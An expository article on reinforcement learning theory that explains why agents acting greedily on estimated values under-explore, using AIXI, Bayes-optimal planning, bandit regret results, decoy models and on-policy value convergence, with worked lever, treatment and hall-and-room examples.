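# Why maximising an estimated value can fail through insufficient exploration, in universal and model-based reinforcement learning

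## The learning problem and the agents in question

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error. The agent starts out not knowing how its environment works. After each action it receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing, and it has to find behaviour that earns a high total over time. Most methods use past experience to estimate how much reward each available action would bring in the long run, then take the action with the highest estimate. But an agent sees the results only of the actions it takes, so if its estimate for some action is too low, it avoids that action and never collects the evidence that would raise the estimate. Textbooks discuss this problem in terms of exploration, which means trying what the agent does not know, and exploitation, which means using what it already knows. Exploration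 is insufficient when the agent tries too little of what it does not know.

AIXI is the test case for whether the failure persists in an agent with unlimited computing power and perfectly rational beliefs. Marcus Hutter defined this ideal agent in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Explaining what AIXI is and how it differs from simpler agents that also maximise an estimate requires a little notation.

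### Acting, observing and scoring

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), sets out the problem in a very general form. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands and the observations camera images, while the reward might come from a human supervisor. The history before step $t$ is $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ to each action after every history, and an environment $\nu$ gives a probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$ to each percept after every history and action. The agent does not know the true environment, $\mu$. There are finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The definition allows environments in which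 situations never recur and in which one action can rule out all later reward.

An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so the theory weights rewards by date. A discount function assigns step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$, with a finite total, and $\Gamma_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k$ is the weight that remains from step $t$ onwards. The usual choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. These weights determine how far ahead the agent in effect looks. The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps after which no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight is left:

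$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon is 459 steps, however old the agent is. With weights that fall off as $1/t^2$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the horizon is about 99 times the agent's current age, so an old agent looks further ahead than a young one. The horizon matters for exploration because an experiment gives up reward now and has to make up for it before the remaining weights become negligible.

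The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it can expect from the present history on, divided by the remaining weight so that it stays between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big].$$

Nobody needs to add up the infinite sum directly, because value obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation. Under geometric discounting it reads

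$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h) \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(hae)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward contained in $e$. The value now is a small share of the next reward plus a large share of the value of wherever that step leads. (For other discount functions, $\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$ and $\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$ take the places of $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$.) Replacing the average over actions by a maximum gives the optimal value $V^*_{\nu}(h)$, the best that any policy can achieve in $\nu$ from that history. If the agent knew $\mu$, it could compute an optimal policy from this equation, and the only obstacle would be computing time. That problem is planning. Learning is harder because $\mu$ is missing.

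In this general form no history ever occurs twice, and experience at one moment carries over to another only if the environment has some structure. The simplest useful structure is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and the current action. The observation then goes by the name of state. A finite MDP is just a pair of tables, one with the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, the other with the expected reward $R(s,a)$. The optimal value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ satisfies

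$$Q^*(s,a) = (1-\gamma)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Many papers leave out the factor $1-\gamma$. Omitting it rescales every value by the same amount and changes no decision. An MDP with a single state is called a bandit, after the slot machine. The agent chooses which of several levers to pull, and each lever has its own fixed distribution of payoffs.

### Three things called an estimated value

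A learning agent must substitute something for the unknown $\mu$. Researchers use "estimated value" for three different results of this substitution, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

The most direct method is to count. If the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ on $n(s,a)$ occasions, and $n(s,a,s')$ of those led to state $s'$, then the estimated transition probability is

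$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)},$$

with an average of past rewards as the estimate of $R(s,a)$. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) writes down estimates of this kind, which an agent can then insert into the Bellman equation and solve as though they were the truth. The result is the value in a single fitted model. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) gives the intuition behind the method: more observations probably make the model more accurate, and the policy that comes out of the planning probably gets closer to the optimal one. What drops out on the way is the reliability of the figures. A frequency of one half from two trials enters the Bellman equation exactly as a frequency of one half from two thousand does. For an action with no trials at all the formula has no answer, and the designer must supply a default.

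A Bayesian agent keeps many models. It starts from a class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments and a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$ for each. Write $\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})$ for the probability that $\nu$ gives to the percepts so far, if the agent takes the actions $a_{<t}$. The mixture is the weighted average

$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}),$$

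and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior,

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}.$$

Environments that predicted the percepts well gain weight, and the others lose it. A deterministic environment gets zero weight after the first percept that contradicts it, whereas an unlikely percept only reduces the weight of a stochastic one. The estimated value of a policy is its weighted average value across the class, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$. The usual assumption is that $\mathcal{M}$ contains the true environment. Leike points out that this assumption is weak when the class is as large as that of all computable environments.

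An agent can also predict the return directly, without a model. Q-learning, the classic example, keeps one number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each step it moves that number slightly towards $(1-\gamma)r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, a weighted sum of the reward just received and the current estimate for the state just reached. This update uses no transition probabilities. Such model-free methods tend to need more data but less computation than model-based ones, which is how Leike explains why they dominated practice when he wrote. Until recently the theory of universal agents was entirely model-based. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces an exception, an agent that learns to predict its own returns from the whole history.

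### Greedy and Bayes-optimal choice

A greedy agent treats its current estimates as true and takes the action they rate highest. These estimates can be Bayesian, in which case the agent averages the environments in its posterior into a single model and plans with the posterior weights held fixed. The Bayes-optimal agent follows a policy $\pi^*_{\xi}$ that maximises $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$, which is computed from the same posterior, but it plans with weights that change as observations arrive. This is because the mixture $\xi$ is itself an environment whose predictions depend on the history. A plan made in $\xi$ therefore accounts for future changes in the posterior, and its later actions can use what the earlier ones reveal.

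A machine with two levers is enough to show the difference. Lever A pays 0.5 on every pull. Lever B pays either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the agent gives the generous case a probability of 0.4. In the frozen average model, B is a lever that pays 0.4 per pull for ever, so the greedy agent pulls A. Pulling A reveals nothing about B, and the greedy agent pulls A for the rest of its life. The Bayes-optimal agent has another policy to consider: pull B once, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise go back to A. The value of that policy is

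$$(1-\gamma)\cdot 0.4 + \gamma\,(0.4 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 0.5) = 0.4 + 0.3\gamma,$$

which beats the 0.5 from lever A whenever $\gamma$ exceeds one third. The agent explores, although no one has given it a bonus for curiosity. It pulls B because a plan with that pull in it earns more reward.

An agent that knew from the start which kind of lever B was would get $0.4 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 0.5 = 0.7$ on average. The Bayes-optimal agent gets $0.3(1-\gamma)$ less, which is the expected value it loses by testing B once. Leike proves the general inequality $V^*_{\xi}(h) \le \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h) V^*_{\nu}(h)$, which means that planning under uncertainty never yields more, in expectation, than learning the truth first and then planning.

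A standard way to write such plans down for finite MDPs is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, following Duff (2002). Each of its states pairs an ordinary state with the posterior over the unknown tables, and every transition changes both. The transition probabilities of this larger process are known because they are the agent's own predictions, so the learning problem becomes a planning problem whose optimal policy is the Bayes-optimal one. The process can have very many states because each possible history can lead to a different posterior. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) calls exact Bayesian reinforcement learning intractable and offers an approximation that averages over many simulated futures and converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations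 goes to infinity.

*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that an optimal explorer reduces only the uncertainty that bears on future return and leaves irrelevant parts of the state space alone. This avoids needless exploration, but it can also keep the agent from discovering a better action. In the lever example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bayes-optimal agent tries B only if it gives the generous case a probability above one eleventh. Below that, it pulls A, and since pulling A never changes the probability, it keeps pulling A even if B in fact pays 1 every time.

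### AIXI

A Bayes-optimal agent's behaviour depends on the class of environments it considers and on its prior over them. Hutter proposed using the widest class that computability allows, with a prior that gives simpler environments more weight.

The prior comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964 for predicting sequences. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its program. A given program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior probability for a sequence is the total probability of all programs whose output begins with that sequence. Short programs dominate the sum, and ten extra bits cost a program a factor of 1,024. Hutter adapted this to an agent by letting the programs read the agent's actions as well, so that each program plays the part of an environment:

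$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{<t}) \text{ begins with } e_{<t}} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The agent learns by eliminating from the sum any program that would have produced percepts other than those it observed. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. Leike notes that the same mixture arises from giving each environment $\nu$ a prior weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$.

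To act, AIXI plans in this mixture by expectimax, which alternates between maximising over its own actions and averaging over the percepts that might follow. Up to a last step $m$, the choice at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big(\gamma_t r_t + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m\big)\, \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}).$$

(Hutter's early version adds up undiscounted rewards over a finite lifetime.) Every maximum after the first sits inside a sum over earlier percepts, so each later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. This is the same kind of plan as in the two-lever example, with every computable environment in place of the two cases. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that actions that are expected to reduce uncertainty in a useful way therefore become high-reward actions in AIXI's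 own calculation, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

The paper of 2000 calls the model AIξ. Hutter (2003), *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, uses the name AIXI, and his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the full theory. Nobody can build the agent. With two actions, two percepts and twenty steps of lookahead, the expectimax tree is finite but has about a trillion leaves. The sum over programs is a harder problem, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever produce the required output. Leike shows that AIXI is not computable in the limit, meaning that no procedure can make successive guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's actions. However, for any chosen $\varepsilon$, some policy that is computable in the limit has a value within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's. Hutter also proposed a version that bounds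 time by $t$ and program length by $l$, with a computation time on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$.

AIXI therefore serves as a limiting case. In 2000 Hutter argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Genewein and colleagues state a narrower claim that still holds, that no agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI can still do poorly in particular environments, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that the hope that it would converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment turned out to be false for some choices of the prior.

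This gap does not arise for a pure predictor. Solomonoff's predictions converge rapidly to the true probabilities whenever the source of the data is computable, and a weather forecast affects neither the weather nor whether the forecaster gets to see it. Hutter made this distinction in his first paper. In sequence prediction and classification, the system's output does not affect which data come in, while a system searching for the minimum of an unknown function determines what it learns by choosing its trials. He observed that a greedy searcher, which goes for the lowest value at every trial, fails. Every reinforcement learning agent also influences which data it receives. Its estimates may be excellent for the histories its own policy produces and badly wrong for the ones it avoids, so the question is when good estimation leads to good action.

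## How an agent that trusts its estimates stops learning

Hutter warns in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can behave very poorly if it plans as though its estimated transition probabilities and rewards were true. This is because the agent may never visit parts of the state space, so its estimates for them stay poor.

Such an agent repeats four steps:

1. It computes $\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)$ and $\hat{R}(s,a)$ from its counts and solves the Bellman equation for the estimated values $\hat{Q}(s,a)$.
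2. In its current state, it takes the action with the highest $\hat{Q}$.
3. It observes a reward and a next state. The count $n(s,a)$ for that one state and action goes up by one, and every other count stays as it was.
4. It goes back to step 1 with the new counts.

This loop corrects an estimate that is too high, because the agent takes the action and gets disappointing results. It does not correct one that is too low for the agent to choose the action, because step 3 then adds no data on it. Hutter notes that $\hat{T}$ improves only as $n(s,a)$ grows, which requires trying every action in every state often enough, and a greedy agent has no incentive to do that. (His remedy, in the same paper, is an imaginary high-reward state that makes rarely tried actions look attractive.)

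### Two treatments

In Hutter's medical example, treatment A cures the first patient, treatment B kills the second, and the greedy agent sticks to A without finding out whether B's failure was just bad luck. Suppose that A cures 50% of patients and B cures 90%. The agent tries each treatment once, then always gives the one with the higher observed cure rate, tossing a coin when the rates are equal.

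| First patient on A | First patient on B | Probability | What the agent does afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| cured | not cured | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | gives A for ever |
| not cured | cured | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | gives B for ever |
| cured | cured | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | switches at first, usually settles on B |
| not cured | not cured | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | tosses coins until the first cure, then keeps that treatment |

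In the top row the agent's estimates are 1 for A and 0 for B. The estimate for A soon falls, but it can never reach 0 because A has already cured one patient, so the agent never returns to B. It loses 0.4 expected cures per patient, and out of a thousand patients it cures about 500 instead of 900. Its estimate for A converges to the true 0.5, with a typical error of under 0.02 after a thousand patients. The agent's forecasts for the patients it treats are therefore excellent (a general theorem guarantees something similar for Bayesian agents), but its estimate for B is still 0.

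The total risk is almost two percentage points higher than 5%, because in the bottom row the first cure comes from A with probability $0.25/(0.25+0.45) \approx 0.36$.

Less extreme estimates help only a little. An agent that starts with a uniform prior over each cure rate has a posterior mean of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B after the results in the top row. It returns to B if A's posterior mean ever drops below 1/3, as it would after four failures in a row. But A cures half its patients, so the probability of this ever happening is only about 15%, by a random-walk calculation. Otherwise the agent gives A for ever.

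### A reward the agent never reaches

In a world with several states, an agent can stop learning even without bad luck. Consider a deterministic world with a hall and a room. In the hall, the agent can *stay*, for a reward of 0.2, or *go* to the room, for no reward. In the room, it can go *back* to the hall, for no reward, or *open* a box, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the room, free to open the box again. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent has stayed in the hall many times and has visited the room once, when it happened to go straight back without opening the box. Hutter's formula sets the transition probabilities of an untried action to 0, so the estimated value of *open* is also 0.

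| State and action | Trials | Estimated value | True optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall, stay | many | 0.200 | 0.83 |
| hall, go | 1 | 0.162 | 0.90 |
| room, back | 1 | 0.180 | 0.81 |
| room, open | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The agent stays in the hall forever because it values staying at 0.2 and *go* at 0.162. Its model of *go* is correct, both in the reward and in where the action leads. It doesn't go because its model is missing an entry one step further on, and the Bellman equation carries the effect back into the value of *go*. More experience of staying doesn't change any of the four estimates, and the agent gets exactly the value it expects from its own policy, 0.2.

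### How often greedy choice fails in a bandit

Researchers have studied greedy choice most thoroughly in bandits, where the usual measure of failure is regret, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best lever from the start. If lever $a$ pays $\mu_a$ on average and the best lever pays $\mu^*$, the expected regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mu^* T - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}\Big].$$

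For fixed payoffs, the regret of good algorithms grows like $\log T$, so their average loss per round goes to zero. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average loss never goes away. In the treatment example, regret is at least $0.05 \times 0.4 \times T = 0.02\,T$. Settling too early on an inferior lever does more harm the longer the game lasts. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore made this point in their 1990s survey, *Reinforcement Learning*.

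*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) recalls the classic argument against greedy choice, which uses two levers with one sample each. The argument looks fragile because, with $N_0$ initial samples of each lever, it needs every sample of the good lever to be 0, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially in $N_0$. For treatment B and ten patients, the probability is one in ten billion.

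Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, showed that the danger is much greater than this. They model customers who arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews of two products and buy the one that looks better. If each customer simply compares average ratings, the customers together carry out the greedy algorithm. Payoffs are 0 or 1, their means keep a fixed distance from both 0 and 1, and $N_0$ is above a small constant that depends on this distance. Then the probability that nobody ever again picks the better product is at least of order

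$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0}}\; e^{-O(N_0 \Delta^2)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two means. When $\Delta$ is below about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the exponential factor is harmless and the bound falls only with the square root of the number of samples. The better product needs only a somewhat unlucky start. Its average then stays put because nobody buys it, while the average of the other product stays above it.

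Because of the exponential factor, a moderate number of trials makes the agent unlikely to choose the wrong treatment when the difference in cure rates is large. With ten initial patients per treatment, B would look worse than A's true rate only if it cured at most four of them, which has a probability of about 0.00015. If the cure rates were 50% and 55%, ten patients per treatment would give little evidence about which was better. The loss per patient would be smaller, but an agent stuck on the wrong treatment would keep incurring it.

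Banihashem and colleagues found that the problem also persists when customers judge each product by any figure within a fixed number of standard errors of its average, when they are pessimistic, and when they are Bayesians with independent beta-distributed beliefs about the two products.

### When one action gives away the value of another

These results assume that data on one lever carry no information about the other, but in many problems they do. If the doctor knew that the two cure rates add up to 140%, learning that A cures 50% of patients would imply that B cures 90%, and the greedy agent would switch to B without deliberate exploration.

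In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly which structures have this effect. In their basic setting, the agent knows a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible reward functions, each of which assigns an average payoff to every lever and has a single best lever. The set contains the true function $f^*$, and the payoffs have Gaussian noise. The agent starts with some warm-up data. In each round, it picks the function in $\mathcal{F}$ with the best least-squares fit to all its data and pulls that function's best lever.

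Whether it succeeds depends on whether $\mathcal{F}$ contains a decoy. This is a function $f_{\text{dec}}$ whose best lever $a_{\text{dec}}$ satisfies

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*),$$

where $a^*$ is the truly best lever. In a decoy world the wrong lever is the best one, and it pays exactly what it pays in the real world, so no amount of pulling it can expose the mistake. For the two treatments, "A cures 50% and B cures 10%" is a decoy. Knowing that the rates add up to 1.4 rules it out.

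If there is no decoy, the greedy agent's regret grows only logarithmically, whatever the warm-up data, because enough pulls of an inferior lever give an accurate estimate of its average payoff, and every function that agrees with this payoff ranks some other lever higher. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each lever, then with some positive probability it pulls the decoy lever forever, so its expected regret is linear. This failure requires the warm-up samples of the other levers to fall close to the decoy's values and the decoy lever's average to stay close to its true mean. The guaranteed probability of failure can be tiny, as Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem shows that the greedy agent can fail in these problems but not how often it will.

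The paper finds decoys for almost all instances of three standard kinds of bandit: those where payoffs are linear in the features of a lever, those where similar levers have similar payoffs, and those where payoffs are polynomial in a number that describes the lever. These examples use finely discretised versions. A separate theorem covers infinite sets of functions but leaves some cases undecided. Greedy choice succeeds when there are no decoys, but so does any other algorithm that stops pulling a lever once it has established what the lever pays and that another lever is better.

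The characterisation extends to reinforcement learning in episodes, with policies in place of levers and complete models in place of reward functions. The agent follows the best policy for its most likely model, and a decoy model has to match the true distribution of rewards and observations under the decoy policy. In the example of the hall and the room, the model in which the box is empty is a decoy, because it agrees with the real world on everything that happens to an agent that stays in the hall, and it makes staying the best policy. The theorem assumes finitely many models, policies and outcomes, and a bound on how much the models can differ in the probability they give to any outcome, so it applies only to a noisy version of this example.

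### Exploration for free

A greedy agent can still learn everything it needs if its circumstances make it try different actions. Changes in context can do this. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees information before each choice, such as a patient's medical record, and the best action depends on that information.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that greedy choice then achieves the best possible growth rate of regret under certain conditions. There are two actions, and the reward of each is a linear function of a bounded context vector $X$ plus noise. The contexts are independent draws from one distribution, and near-ties between the actions are not too common. The decisive condition, covariate diversity, is that for some $\lambda_0 > 0$ and every vector $u$,

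$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[X X^{\top}\, \mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. With linear estimates, the agent in effect draws a plane through the origin of the space of contexts and uses one action on each side of it. The condition guarantees that the contexts on either side vary in every direction. Both actions therefore keep receiving the data that a regression needs, however wrong the current estimates are.

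Covariate diversity is a strong requirement. Suppose one coordinate of the context is always 1, which is the usual way to let a treatment be better or worse by the same amount for everybody. If $u$ is $-1$ in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere, no context satisfies $X^{\top}u \ge 0$, and the condition fails. An agent that thinks one treatment is worse for all patients will never give it to any of them. Without covariate diversity, greedy choice may still converge to the optimal policy, but it can also fail with positive probability, which makes its expected regret linear. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which acts greedily while testing whether its estimates are converging fast enough, and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if they are not.

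Later theory strengthened the case for greedy choice. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) finds that in linear problems with diverse data, greedy choice almost matches the Bayesian regret rate of the best algorithm for the same problem. Bastani and colleagues also cite a comparison in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. Linearity matters as much as diversity, because it lets the agent extrapolate from contexts where it has used an action to those where it has not. Slivkins and colleagues show that decoys are common again when the agent may assume only that similar contexts and actions have similar payoffs.

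Having a very large number of actions also provides free exploration. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, study bandits with at least $\sqrt{T}$ levers, such as an online shop with a huge catalogue. They draw each lever's average payoff from a prior under which the chance of being within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so many levers are close to the best. The greedy agent pulls every lever once and then always pulls the one with the best average so far. It discards many good levers after unlucky payoffs, but it needs to keep only one. For payoffs of 0 or 1, the average of a lever close to the maximum has a probability of at least 0.2 of never falling below a high threshold. With twenty such levers, the probability that all their averages fall below the threshold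 is about 1%.

If the agent first picks about $\sqrt{T}$ levers at random and ignores the rest, its regret with such payoffs grows like $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is the best any algorithm can do in this setting. For Gaussian payoffs the proven rate is a weaker $T^{2/3}$. In simulations this version beat the standard exploring algorithms, which pulled inferior levers too often. The advantage depends on having many levers, however. When Bayati and colleagues cut the levers from 300 to 8 in an experiment with contexts from a letter-recognition dataset, the greedy algorithm did much worse. Jedor and Louëdec (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, extend the positive results to infinite and continuous sets of actions and recommend greedy choice for many such problems, while acknowledging that its regret can grow linearly in the standard bandit problem.

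None of this helps the agent in the hall. Its context never changes, and only one of its two actions leads towards the box.

### Two faults that look similar

An agent can also perform badly because it has too little data of the kind it is already collecting. If A cures seven of its first ten patients, the estimate of 0.7 is wrong, but the next thousand patients on A will correct it. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of patients, and the agent supplies those patients by continuing to choose A. But a million more patients on A would leave the error about B at 0.9. A designer can distinguish the two problems by asking whether the estimate would improve if the agent kept behaving as it does now. The agent needs more time if it would, and has to behave differently if it wouldn't.

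The other fault lies in planning. An agent may account correctly for what it will learn and still not explore, because it looks ahead too short a distance for the information to pay. Take again the choice between lever A, which always pays 0.5, and lever B, which always pays either 1 or 0, but let the probability of the generous case be 0.1. With $m$ pulls to go, testing B once and then keeping the better lever yields

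$$0.1 + (m-1)(0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.5) = 0.55\,m - 0.45,$$

which exceeds the $0.5\,m$ from lever A only if $m$ is greater than 9. Suppose the game lasts a thousand pulls, but the agent plans five pulls ahead and makes a new plan after each. It rejects the test every time, although at the start the test was worth about 50 units of reward. Planning ten pulls ahead would be enough to make it try B.

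Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, describe this fault in MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI on a smaller scale. With a discount factor of 0.99999, the effective horizon is around 100,000 steps, which is too many to simulate at every decision. In the tasks they discuss, the program searches only to the end of the current episode. An agent that knows the rules of PacMan can rightly maximise its score in the current game, even if it will play a thousand games. Sunehag and Hutter call this strategy a potentially fatal mistake for an agent that is still learning the rules, because the agent is likely to explore too little and keep a severely suboptimal policy. The program's developers compensated by adding random exploratory moves.

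A longer horizon doesn't encourage exploration in an agent that plans with frozen estimates, because its plans don't account for anything it might learn. Raising the discount factor in the hall from 0.9 to 0.999 increases the estimated value of *go* from 0.162 to 0.1996, but staying is still worth 0.2, so the agent stays.

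## Checking which actions the value estimate is right about

The agent in the hall expects a value of 0.2 from staying and gets exactly that, but its estimate for opening the box is as wrong as it could be. Bayesian agents can end up in the same position. If the prior gives the true environment positive weight, the agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, whether the policy is good or bad. Leike calls this on-policy value convergence. The proof has three steps, which also show what the result doesn't cover.

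### From a positive prior weight to correct values

A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ together assign a probability $\nu^\pi(h)$ to every history $h$. Suppose that the agent follows $\pi$, the true environment is $\mu$ and the agent's mixture is $\xi$. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, and $w(\mu)\mu$ is one of them, so

$$\xi^\pi(h) \ge w(\mu)\, \mu^\pi(h) \quad \text{for every finite history } h.$$

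This property, called dominance, means that the mixture can underestimate the probability of what happens by a factor of at most $1/w(\mu)$, however long the history grows.

The next step is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It concerns the total variation distance, the largest disagreement between two distributions about any event:

$$D(h) = \sup_A \big|\,\xi^\pi(A \mid h) - \mu^\pi(A \mid h)\,\big|.$$

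The event $A$ may involve the whole infinite future, for example "the reward never again falls below 0.5". The theorem requires that every event with probability zero under $\xi^\pi$ also has probability zero under $\mu^\pi$, which dominance guarantees. Under this condition, $D(h_{<t})$ goes to zero with probability one along the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$.

The ratio $Y_t = \xi^\pi(h_{<t})/\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$ shows roughly why. Under $\mu^\pi$ it is a martingale, so its expected next value always equals its present value. A non-negative martingale converges with probability one, and by dominance this one is never below $w(\mu)$, so its limit is not zero and $Y_{t+1}/Y_t$ tends to 1. $Y_{t+1}/Y_t$ is the probability the mixture gave to the latest percept divided by the probability $\mu$ gave it. This argument yields agreement about the next few steps, and Blackwell and Dubins extended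 it to the entire future.

The last step goes from probabilities to values. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, and two distributions at distance $D$ cannot disagree about such an expectation by more than $D$. Therefore

$$\big|V^\pi_\xi(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h)\big| \le D(h),$$

and the error in the agent's estimate of its own value goes to zero. (Sunehag and Hutter have an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in this bound because they do not rescale values.)

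Because merging covers the whole future, the result holds even if the effective horizon grows over time. Leike proves the same convergence for an agent that, instead of averaging over many models, uses one at a time, the one with the shortest combined description of model and data. His result is weaker for a prior that also penalises slow programs. With that prior, in environments that an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, the error vanishes only on average over time, and only if the effective horizon is bounded.

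In a deterministic environment, an agent with a deterministic policy makes few wrong predictions about the results of the actions it takes. Suppose it always predicts the percept it considers most probable. Each wrong prediction at least halves the probability that the mixture gives to the percepts so far. By dominance, this probability never falls below $w(\mu)$, so the agent makes at most $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$ wrong predictions. With a prior weight of 1/1,024 on the true environment, it makes at most ten in its lifetime.

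### Why untaken actions are not covered

Dominance holds for every sequence of actions, but for sequences the agent avoids, it means only that the agent has not ruled out the true environment. Merging also requires data, which the agent gets only from the actions it takes under $\pi$. The value bound holds for any other policy $\tilde\pi$ too, but it then depends on the distance between $\xi^{\tilde\pi}$ and $\mu^{\tilde\pi}$, which need not shrink while the agent follows $\pi$.

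For a policy that randomises, the cover is a matter of degree. If $\pi$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid h)$, the definition of $D$ implies that

$$\big|V^\pi_\xi(ha) - V^\pi_\mu(ha)\big| \le \frac{D(h)}{\pi(a \mid h)},$$

where $V^\pi(ha)$ is the value of taking $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. For an action that the policy takes one time in a hundred, the bound is a hundred times weaker, but it still goes to zero as long as the probability stays at one in a hundred. If the probability itself shrinks towards zero, the bound may never become useful, and for an action that the policy never takes there is no bound at all.

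### Two sources of lost value

Now let $\pi$ be the Bayes-optimal policy, so that $V^\pi_\xi = V^*_\xi$. Adding and subtracting this quantity splits the agent's loss into two parts:

$$V^*_\mu - V^\pi_\mu = \underbrace{(V^*_\mu - V^*_\xi)}_{\text{underrating}} + \underbrace{(V^\pi_\xi - V^\pi_\mu)}_{\text{forecast error}}.$$

All the values are measured from the present history, so the loss does not include reward that earlier mistakes have put out of reach. The forecast error goes to zero by on-policy convergence, so any lasting loss must come from underrating, meaning that the agent believes the best achievable value is lower than it is.

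The two-lever machine, where lever A gives a reward of 0.5 and lever B gives either 1 or 0, illustrates both parts. The figures are for $\gamma = 0.9$, before the first pull.

| Prior probability that B pays 1 | What B really pays | Underrating | Forecast error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

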